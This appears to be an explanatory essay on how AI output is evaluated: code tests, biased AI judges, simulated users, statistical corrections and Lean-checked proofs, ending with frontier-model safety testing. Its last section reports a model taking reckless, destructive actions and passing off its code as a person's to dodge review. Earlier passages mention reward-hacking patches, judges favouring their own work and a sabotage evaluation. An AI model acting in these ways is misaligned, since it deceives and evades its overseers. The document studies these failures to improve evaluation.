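Better tests are enough when the output contains everything the user cares about and the evaluator can check it on inputs that the maker could not predict. Kernels come close to this, because an evaluator can compare the answers with known ones, measure the time and reject anything faster than the chip allows. The evaluator should run the test, prevent the program from accessing the checking software, and have agents attack the verifier before relying on it. Proof checkers, which test every step of a mathematical argument, are probably the best verifiers of this kind. Tests may also be enough for a script that someone will use only once, since nobody will have to maintain it.

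Someone has to read the code when its users need things that the output doesn't show. Tests can't easily reveal whether another programmer will understand a patch a year later, or whether it opens a security hole that nobody thought to test for. METR raises the possibility that tidy code and documentation will matter less once AI agents do most of the maintenance. That may be true of formatting, but an agent that inherits a half-fixed bug will have the same trouble with it as a person. Reading the code would not show that an agent had copied a published solution or deleted another team's file, so an evaluator also needs the record of what the agent did.

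An evaluator can learn a lot from reading a sample of patches, even though AI agents write far more code than people can read. If 10% of the patches that pass are bad, a reader who carefully examines 30 random ones has about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad patch. The highest-scoring patches deserve a separate look, because a search for the best score tends to favor patches that cheat. Each fault a reader finds can become a new test, which takes almost no effort to run on the unread patches.

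## AI models graded by AI judges on AI-written questions

Automatic tests work for code, but no simple program can decide whether a chatbot gave good medical advice or dealt well with an angry customer. Evaluators used to pay people to write the questions, play the customers and grade the answers. Language models now do all three jobs. To test an airline's booking assistant, for example, a developer could have one model invent 1,000 requests and the right outcome for each, a second play the passengers, and a third grade the conversations. A language model that grades another model's output is called an AI judge.

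These models can make the same errors because they learned from much the same text. Suppose they all give 48 hours as the limit for cancelling a ticket with a full refund, when the airline's limit is 24. The first model writes 48 hours into the answer key, the assistant offers it, the simulated passenger accepts it and the judge passes it. The shared error would give the assistant a perfect score.

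### Two reading tests rewritten by a language model

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used a language model to rebuild two reading tests that people had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic. In one CondaQA passage, nearly all of a man's possessions burn except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. Each question is also asked about edited versions of its passage. In one edited version of this passage, the guitar burns too. A model that guesses will usually get at least one version wrong.

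The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the original tests. The instructions for human question-writers worked poorly as prompts, so the researchers broke the job into steps. The model wrote eight candidate questions for each passage, and the researchers used further calls to a model to filter out any that broke a rule, such as needing outside knowledge. One of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions in the final version valid, meaning they followed the original guidelines.

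Sixteen language researchers compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones. They rated the generated ones valid more often in four of six categories and preferred them slightly more often in most categories. But when Gill and colleagues gave both versions of CondaQA to five models, the generated version was generally easier.

| Model | Accuracy, human-written | Accuracy, generated | Full sets right, human-written | Full sets right, generated |
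|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 79.7% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 84.1% | 37.2% | 47.7% |
| o3-mini | 72.4% | 83.1% | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 81.4% | 51.2% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7% | 76.3% | 39.5% | 38.6% |

A full set is a question asked about all four versions of its passage. On this measure, Llama fell from first place to last. OpenAI's three models all improved, while the other two did worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated questions, and favouritism would produce that pattern, but there were only 44 generated sets, so chance could explain much of it.

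On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions. This gap overstates how much easier the generated questions were, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other human-written DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The CondaQA comparison doesn't have this problem. But in both tests the researchers kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, which may have removed some hard ones.

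A newer model might write harder questions. But anyone who read the generated questions one at a time would have approved most of them without noticing that the test had become easier.

### Simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models play customers in tau-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models dealing with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

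Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start and to stay calm when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When the researchers told one model to behave more like the people in the study, it resembled them more in some features but less overall.

A fixed deduction from the agent's score would not correct for this. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested simulated users that had been made to give one agent kinder feedback than the others. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranking, but three existing sets of checks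 on simulated users did not detect it.

### Agreement with people

Researchers usually check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this for violations of a conduct rubric in chatbot replies, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) for models' responses to users who disagree with them, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) for suggested improvements to user interfaces. All three report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

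| Task | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of a conduct rubric | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Responses to disagreement | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Interface improvements | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The first two judges did nearly as well as a second person would have. Judges can do even better on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), judges that only had to extract facts, such as the diagnoses listed in an answer, reached F1 scores of at least 0.97 when a clinician checked their work.

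A judge can agree with people on most answers and still give an inaccurate average score if its errors mostly go in one direction. If two people disagree about 12% of answers and each is stricter half the time, their average grades will match. But if a judge disagrees with people about 12% of answers and is always more lenient, it will raise the score by 12 points. The interface judge tended to be too lenient at first, with a false-positive rate of 43%. An instruction to be conservative raised its kappa from 0.40 to the 0.48 in the table.

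### Eight models judging one another's medical answers

A judge's errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question in the role of a specialist. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, scoring them on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranking them from first to eighth. The answers carried no names and appeared in random order.

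The best model in such a test should often prefer its own answers, so counting those preferences would not measure bias. Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They took the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer and subtracted the rank from its own model. A positive difference means that the model ranked its answer more favourably than the others did. (The two columns of ranks below follow from the study's published win rates and differences.)

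| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

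All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). About an eighth of that arises because the other judges push an answer down when they move their own up. Self-preference could have a large effect on a leaderboard. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the only judge, it would finish at or near the top, but the other seven judges ranked it slightly below the middle. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

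Hiding the models' names didn't reduce their bias towards their own work, which averaged 1.24 places on 200 questions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the five criteria did little, leaving the average at 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. The models also favoured their own work in 200 simulated consultations, by 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

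The study can't show that a model was wrong to rank its own answer highly. A model probably writes and judges answers by the same standard, and that standard could be better than the other judges'. A review by doctors could help settle this, but it was incomplete when the paper came out.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this difficulty by using tasks with known right answers. They asked judges whether code would pass certain tests, and compared the verdicts with the real results. Most judges were more likely to say that failing code would pass if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. A likely reason is that a model that misreads a problem while writing the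 code misreads it again while judging.

### Similar models, presentation and panels

Choosing a judge that is a different model from the same company may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models, with judges that never saw their own output. Answers still got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the others. Judges tended to favour text that they found more predictable. This statistically accounts for much of the difference, but doesn't prove the cause. The family preference was smallest for Llama models, in which *Play Favorites* (2025) had found none.

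The order of the answers mattered more. When Awuni and colleagues showed a judge the same two answers in reverse order, it changed its choice 55.4% of the time. The models tested were older. An evaluator can run both orders and count a reversal as a tie, though this discards some real preferences.

Length is harder to correct for. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, but longer answers may also have been more complete. The judge's instructions also matter. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples given to a judge and found that using mostly accepted answers raised benchmark accuracy by up to 26.8 points. Using mostly rejected answers did not lower it in the same way.

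Many evaluators use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is equivalent to roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. This panel was therefore equivalent to about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could bring it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

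Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of sentences that also divide people. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel that compared chatbot answers, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 versions of judges counted as only 2.6 independent votes, but together they still did better than any one of them. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

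### Subtracting the judge's average error

An evaluator can also accept that the judge is biased and measure the bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this with prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The judge grades a large number of answers, and people grade a small random sample that the judge grades too. The evaluator averages the judge's grades and subtracts its mean error on the sample:

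corrected score = (1/*n*) Σ Ŷᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here Ŷ is the judge's grade and Y the human grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first sum covers the *n* answers that only the judge graded, and the second covers the *m* answers that both graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would average to the score human graders would have given.

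Suppose an AI judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers, graded by both the judge and people, the judge passes 80% and people pass 68%, so the judge is 12 points too lenient. The corrected score is 78 − 12 = 66%.

Suppose also that the judge and the people disagree about 16% of the sample, or 64 answers. To produce a net difference of 12 points, the judge must have passed 56 answers that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. The variance of the corrected score is then about

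0.78 × 0.22 / 10,000 + (0.16 − 0.12²) / 400 = 0.000017 + 0.000364

The square root of the total is about 0.0195. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.8 points, so the 95% interval is about 62% to 70%. Without the correction, the evaluator would have reported 78% with a margin of 0.8 points, which looks far more precise but is probably about 12 points too high.

The 400 human grades alone would have given 68%, with an interval of about 63% to 73%. Adding the 10,000 machine grades narrows the interval by only about a sixth, as much as roughly 170 more human grades would have. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 answers that have both human and machine grades, so another million machine grades would hardly help. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human grades needed by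 more than half.

The method assumes that the answers people grade are a random sample from the same population as the other answers. If people grade only short answers and the judge is more lenient with long ones, the correction will be too small. An evaluator who compares several models also needs a sample for each, because judges are more lenient with some models' answers than with others'. With eight models and 400 answers each, people would have to grade 3,200 answers.

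The method also depends on the human grades being reliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human graders can overlook misinformation and give too much weight to signs of authority. Even perfect grading can't fix the questions. If a model wrote questions that were too easy, a correctly graded 66% would still be a score on an easy test.

### Borrowing human grades from earlier evaluations

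If people have not graded any answers from a newly released model, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) proposes using earlier evaluations. For each earlier model scored by both people and the judge, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the human score. The spread of these gaps shows how wrong the judge tends to be, and the evaluator adds this spread to the judge's score for the new model.

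Suppose there are 39 earlier models and the evaluator wants a 90% interval. In the simplest version of the method, the evaluator sorts the 39 gaps and takes the second smallest and second largest. If these are −6 and +2 points and the judge gives the new model a win rate of 55%, the interval runs from 49% to 57%. The interval needn't be centred on the judge's score, because the judge may tend to err in one direction.

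The guarantee depends on task exchangeability, which means shuffling the old and new evaluations would not change the probabilities. In effect, the new model must be a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. Tan and Zrnic also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as this assumption fails, and they let the evaluator give more weight to the most relevant past cases.

One test of the method used 280,737 comparisons from the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, with both human votes and predictions from a model trained to imitate them. Treating the predictions as real votes gave 90% intervals that contained the human win rate for only 19% of the 73 models. The simplest version of the new method gave intervals that contained it for 91.8% of the models and were typically 3.2 points wide. It did less well on opinion surveys in which a language model simulated the respondents. Those intervals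 contained the true average 97% of the time, but they were typically about 30 points wide on a 100-point scale, too wide for most purposes.

The Arena test held out one model at a time and used all the others as history, including newer ones. A real evaluator has only older models to learn from, and the new model may be unlike them. A developer might even have trained it to score well with that judge, which would make the old gaps a poor guide. Tan and Zrnic say that researchers must justify the assumption in each case, and that the guarantee holds on average over many tasks, not for any particular one.

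### When nobody can supply the right grade

Without a human sample or relevant history, an evaluator can't tell whether high scores come from a fair judge grading good answers or a lenient judge grading poor ones. Adding more judges would help only a little, because they tend to make the same errors.

Using human graders doesn't solve the problem if people can't judge the task either. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI. Two experts chose the same report 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, so it was close to expert opinion, but the experts disagreed too often for their opinion to be strong evidence of which report was better. The comparison also covered only ten pairs.

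Prediction-powered inference can't remove an error that people and the judge both make, because it corrects the judge's scores using the difference between their grades, and a shared error doesn't appear in that difference. Suppose that in the earlier example a tenth of the answers that people would pass contain a serious mistake that neither they nor the judge detects. The true score would then be about 59%, below the 62% to 70% interval.

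An evaluator could test the judge by planting mistakes in correct answers and counting how many it catches, as researchers did when they altered claims in an AI scientist's report. This requires some answers that are already known to be correct. It would also test only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant, which are probably easier to catch than the ones experts miss.

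## Mathematical answers and computer-checked proofs

In some parts of mathematics, a computer can determine whether a submission is right without a human or AI judge. It can compare the final answer with an answer key, but this leaves the reasoning unchecked. A stronger method is to have a program check every step of a complete proof.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained language models on school word problems with whole-number answers. A model given outcome-based feedback learns only from whether its final answer was right, while one given process-based feedback learns from the individual steps, for example by imitating worked solutions that people wrote.

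Each model attempted every problem 96 times. The researchers then took either the most common answer or the attempt that a scoring model rated highest. They had trained the scoring model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer.

| Training | How the researchers chose the answer | Final answer wrong | Faulty reasoning, among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
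| Worked solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Scoring model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Scoring model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

On 1,000 problems, the models in the first two rows would get 765 and 777 right, so an evaluator with only an answer key would see little difference between them. But about 151 of the first model's right answers and 89 of the second's would have a faulty step in their solutions. These figures are rough because the people who marked the steps often disagreed. The first model's share of right answers with a faulty step, 19.8%, would be 7.9% if both markers had to object to a solution and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

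In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the solver must find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, but its working included "there are 2 days in a day".

Outcome-based feedback did better when Uesato and colleagues trained a model on the scoring model's ratings instead of the answer key. The share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell to 5.5%, although nobody had marked individual steps. The scoring model had apparently learned to recognise bad steps because that was easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

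They conclude that outcome-based feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. An answer key is a complete measure for someone who only wants to know how many masks to buy, but not for a pupil who wants to learn the method.

### Proofs marked by hand

Other problems ask for a proof, and a right answer without one is worth very little. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven leading models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts with olympiad experience marked the written proofs out of 42 points. The best model averaged 12.6 points, or 30%, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%, although the best models of the time matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

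Some of the faults look like habits from training on final answers. Models often treated a pattern in a few small cases as a general rule, which is a reasonable way to guess a number but not to prove a result. One model correctly worked out that all even numbers met a condition, then gave 2 as its final answer.

AI judges could not replace the experts. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while the experts gave them 0.9, even though o3-mini had a marking scheme and a correct solution to compare against.

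Those scores are now far out of date. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and some of the proofs were too long for anyone to check by hand. The people running these systems had a computer check the proofs instead.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software that lets a person or a program write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The 2026 results below all use one called Lean.

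In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even therefore starts with *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and needs a number that gives their sum when added to itself. That number is *k* + *m*, because (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*) equals (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*) by the rules for reordering a sum.

A textbook would skip the reordering, but Lean requires it, though Lean users can have other programs fill in routine steps. The finished record goes to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. It rejects the record at the first bad step, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the person or AI that found the proof.

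Checking a proof by computer is still outcome-only evaluation, because the proof is the submitted result and the kernel doesn't check how it was found. Hidden selection does no harm here, because a sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false statement, however many times somebody tries. It also doesn't matter if all the provers make the same mistake, because the kernel would reject every proof that contained it.

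### Infinite speeds in the equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as a continuous substance instead of separate molecules. Engineers and forecasters use them to model aircraft, weather and blood flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

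OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of AI agents to work on 1 September, telling some to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer roughly 88 hours after the start. The agents constructed a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

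The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Nobody has to read them to know that the theorem is true. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

In OpenAI's theorem, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. The official problem allows such a force in the versions that ask for a breakdown, so the theorem solves the problem as posed. But it left open whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard this as the real question. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can break down without such a force. Their proof also has a Lean version.

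Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy. A computer calculates an approximate flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then converts it into an exact solution. The calculation alone could not have proved a breakdown, because even an enormous speed is finite and might come from numerical error. The rigorous argument rules out such an error by limiting how far the approximation can be from an exact solution. Nobody can supply a proof like that for a simulated patient, because the simulation has to be compared with a human body rather than an equation.

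### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Any two of them combine to make another in the collection, and each has an inverse. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Their classification lists all of them, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

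Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff, directing dozens of AI agents, rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about six working years.

The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and mistakes in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The biggest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key assertion in John Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem fails for the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom and two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, closed the gap with a new theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, although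 the published proof was wrong.

Experts could read Walter's argument for 40 years, so a check on the finished proof did better here than human review. But the list of errors came from Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, not from the kernel. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, they followed the original proof and recorded where they had to depart from it. If the agents had proved the final theorem another way, Lean would have accepted that too, and the mistakes in the articles could have gone unnoticed.

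### A true statement that misses the point

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Suppose a bank wants proof that an account can never be overdrawn, and a programmer writes this in Lean:

`theorem never_overdrawn (deposits withdrawals : ℕ) : 0 ≤ deposits - withdrawals := Nat.zero_le _`

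Lean accepts the proof. But the symbol ℕ means that the amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem is therefore true of every account, including one whose owner has deposited £3 and withdrawn £5.

Definitions can also make a theorem trivial. If someone defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the 18 families, the classification could be proved in one line, but it would not establish how many sporadic groups there are. A reader of Axiom's 43.1 million lines can skip nearly all of them but has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on.

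Mathematicians do raise this objection. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) about an earlier announcement of a Navier–Stokes proof, one Lean user looked at the formal version of the problem that the proof relied on. The user remembered the source of that formal version as mostly AI-generated and full of issues.

### What the Yang–Mills committee reviewed

Another Millennium Prize problem asks, in part, for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the physics of subatomic particles, exists as a mathematically well-defined object. OpenAI took a Lean proof of this to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones,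 and whether the proof agreed with the informal version.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Such a gap can arise because a theory of particles that never affect one another can satisfy many of the general requirements for a quantum theory, and is far easier to construct. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

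The committee had much less to do than check the whole proof by hand, because a computer had already established whether each step was valid. The review still took some of the field's leading specialists several weeks. The committee kept the material private during the review, which was controversial. The experience persuaded its members that a short hold is useful, but they decided that the physics community should set any such policy, and they released the remaining material marked as unassessed.

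### Axioms and the kernel

Every Lean proof rests on axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof, and users can add their own. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, set out to state the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it. To do this, van Doorn openly added an axiom named "omitted", from which any statement follows, even 0 = 1. A reader can check for such additions in seconds with a Lean command that lists the axioms behind a theorem.

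A bug in a proof assistant's kernel is harder to rule out, and researchers have found such bugs before. An ordinary mathematical mistake is unlikely to get through, because it would have to happen to trigger the bug. A system that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever passes is more likely to find such a bug, just as similar searches find holes in weak tests of code, so hidden selection among attempts could matter again.

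The best precaution is to check the same proof with a second kernel that other people wrote independently. If each kernel had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a particular false proof, and their faults were unrelated, there would be a 1 in a million chance of both passing it.

### The proof that people read

OpenAI published Lean files with its paper, but that doesn't mean a computer checked the paper itself. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They took the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a wrong proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked a chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof, but the written proof was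 still wrong.

OpenAI's paper and Lean files also differ. One result in the paper uses the derivatives of one function to bound those of another. To bound k derivatives, the paper needs k + 4 derivatives of the first function. The closest result in Lean needs k + 5, which makes it weaker. The paper and the Lean files also use different formulas and arguments for an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. These differences matter to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results, because Lean may never have checked that result in the form printed. They cast no doubt on the final theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong.

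Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their claim covers all possible texts, and particular ones may be much easier. When they pointed a chatbot to each of the two passages in OpenAI's paper, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes.

Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof existed only in Lean, with no written version. Tao ranked it last of three new results by how well people had digested them, and expected the digestion to take some time. Mathematicians want ideas they can use on other problems as well as a proof that Lean accepts, so for them, as for the pupil with the face masks, the reasoning is part of the product.

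### Who deserves the credit

Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes after learning that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this and says it started after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with the pair, that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says it thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

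The Lean files would be equally valid on either account, so they don't favor one over the other. The relevant evidence would be prompts, access logs and records of training data, most of which only OpenAI has. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

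The Yang–Mills committee similarly concluded that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. The committee could find this by comparing the proof with the literature, but a proof checker's kernel does not check citations.

### Why few products can be checked this way

Lean can check a claim only if somebody can express all of it in definitions, and most claims about products are partly about the physical world. Even the Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations rather than real fluids. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so OpenAI describes the singularity as a breakdown in how the equations model a fluid. An aircraft designer still needs a wind tunnel to find out how well the equations describe the air over a wing.

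A maker can prove some useful things about the software inside a product. The developer of an artificial pancreas could prove that its algorithm never orders more than a set amount of insulin in an hour, whatever the glucose sensor reports. The proof would not show that this amount is safe for a patient who has skipped lunch, because that depends on the patient's body, which nobody can define completely. The maker of a self-driving car could prove that its software never steers into a lane it has marked as closed, but the proof would still be valid if the car failed to recognise the cones and drove into roadworks.

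Computer-checked proof works best for software whose job can be defined exactly, such as encrypting a message or sorting a list, but even then the specification must be written carefully. A buyer might ask for proof that a sorting program always returns its items in order. A program that always returned an empty list would meet that requirement, so the buyer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

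## Safety tests of frontier AI models

Nobody has defined safe behaviour precisely enough for Lean to check it, so companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have to rely on tests. When a company releases one, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in testing. Some companies also write a risk report, in which they use this evidence to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. The company generally chooses and runs most of the tests and writes up the results, and its own models do much of the work.

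The simplest evidence is a score on an automated test. A company might send the model 1,000 requests for help with something dangerous and count the refusals. An AI-run audit is more open-ended. One model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions, such as the contents of a file it opens. A judge model then reads the exchange and grades the behaviour. The auditor can try hundreds of situations without giving the tested model access to a real computer. The written report adds other kinds of evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also covers the company's experience with earlier models, its monitoring of training, and the model's ability to keep secrets.

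### One system card

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and, with extra safeguards, released the same model to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both is more than 300 pages long and rates their alignment risk as "very low". Alignment risk is the risk that a model does harm by acting against its developers' intentions, rather than by helping a person who wants to do harm.

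| Anthropic's conclusion | Evidence from its own testing | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 behaves about as well as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 | AI-run audit, automated monitoring of trial use, targeted tests, analysis of the model's internal activity | UK AISI and Andon Labs |
| It is well below Anthropic's engineers at AI research | Set tasks, examples of internal use, measures of how much it speeds up research | METR, whose results were consistent with this |
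| Its safeguards against misuse for hacking are extremely hard to break | Attempts by Anthropic to break them | UK AISI, a public bug bounty and others |

Outsiders therefore tested parts of the case, but Anthropic drew the overall conclusion. The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. This review may catch omissions and inconsistencies, but a Claude model could easily share blind spots with the model under test. AI judges often favour their own work, and Anthropic ran a separate test for this bias.

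An outside test can find no sign of one danger and leave others unexamined. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two models often refused to help. The result is reassuring about sabotage but provides little evidence about whether a model would attack a stranger's software to finish a task.

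The card that gave the "very low" rating also contained some warning of that. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. In one example from everyday use at the company, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review. Seven weeks after the card came out, a government tester found much worse behavior.

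### A test that reached real people

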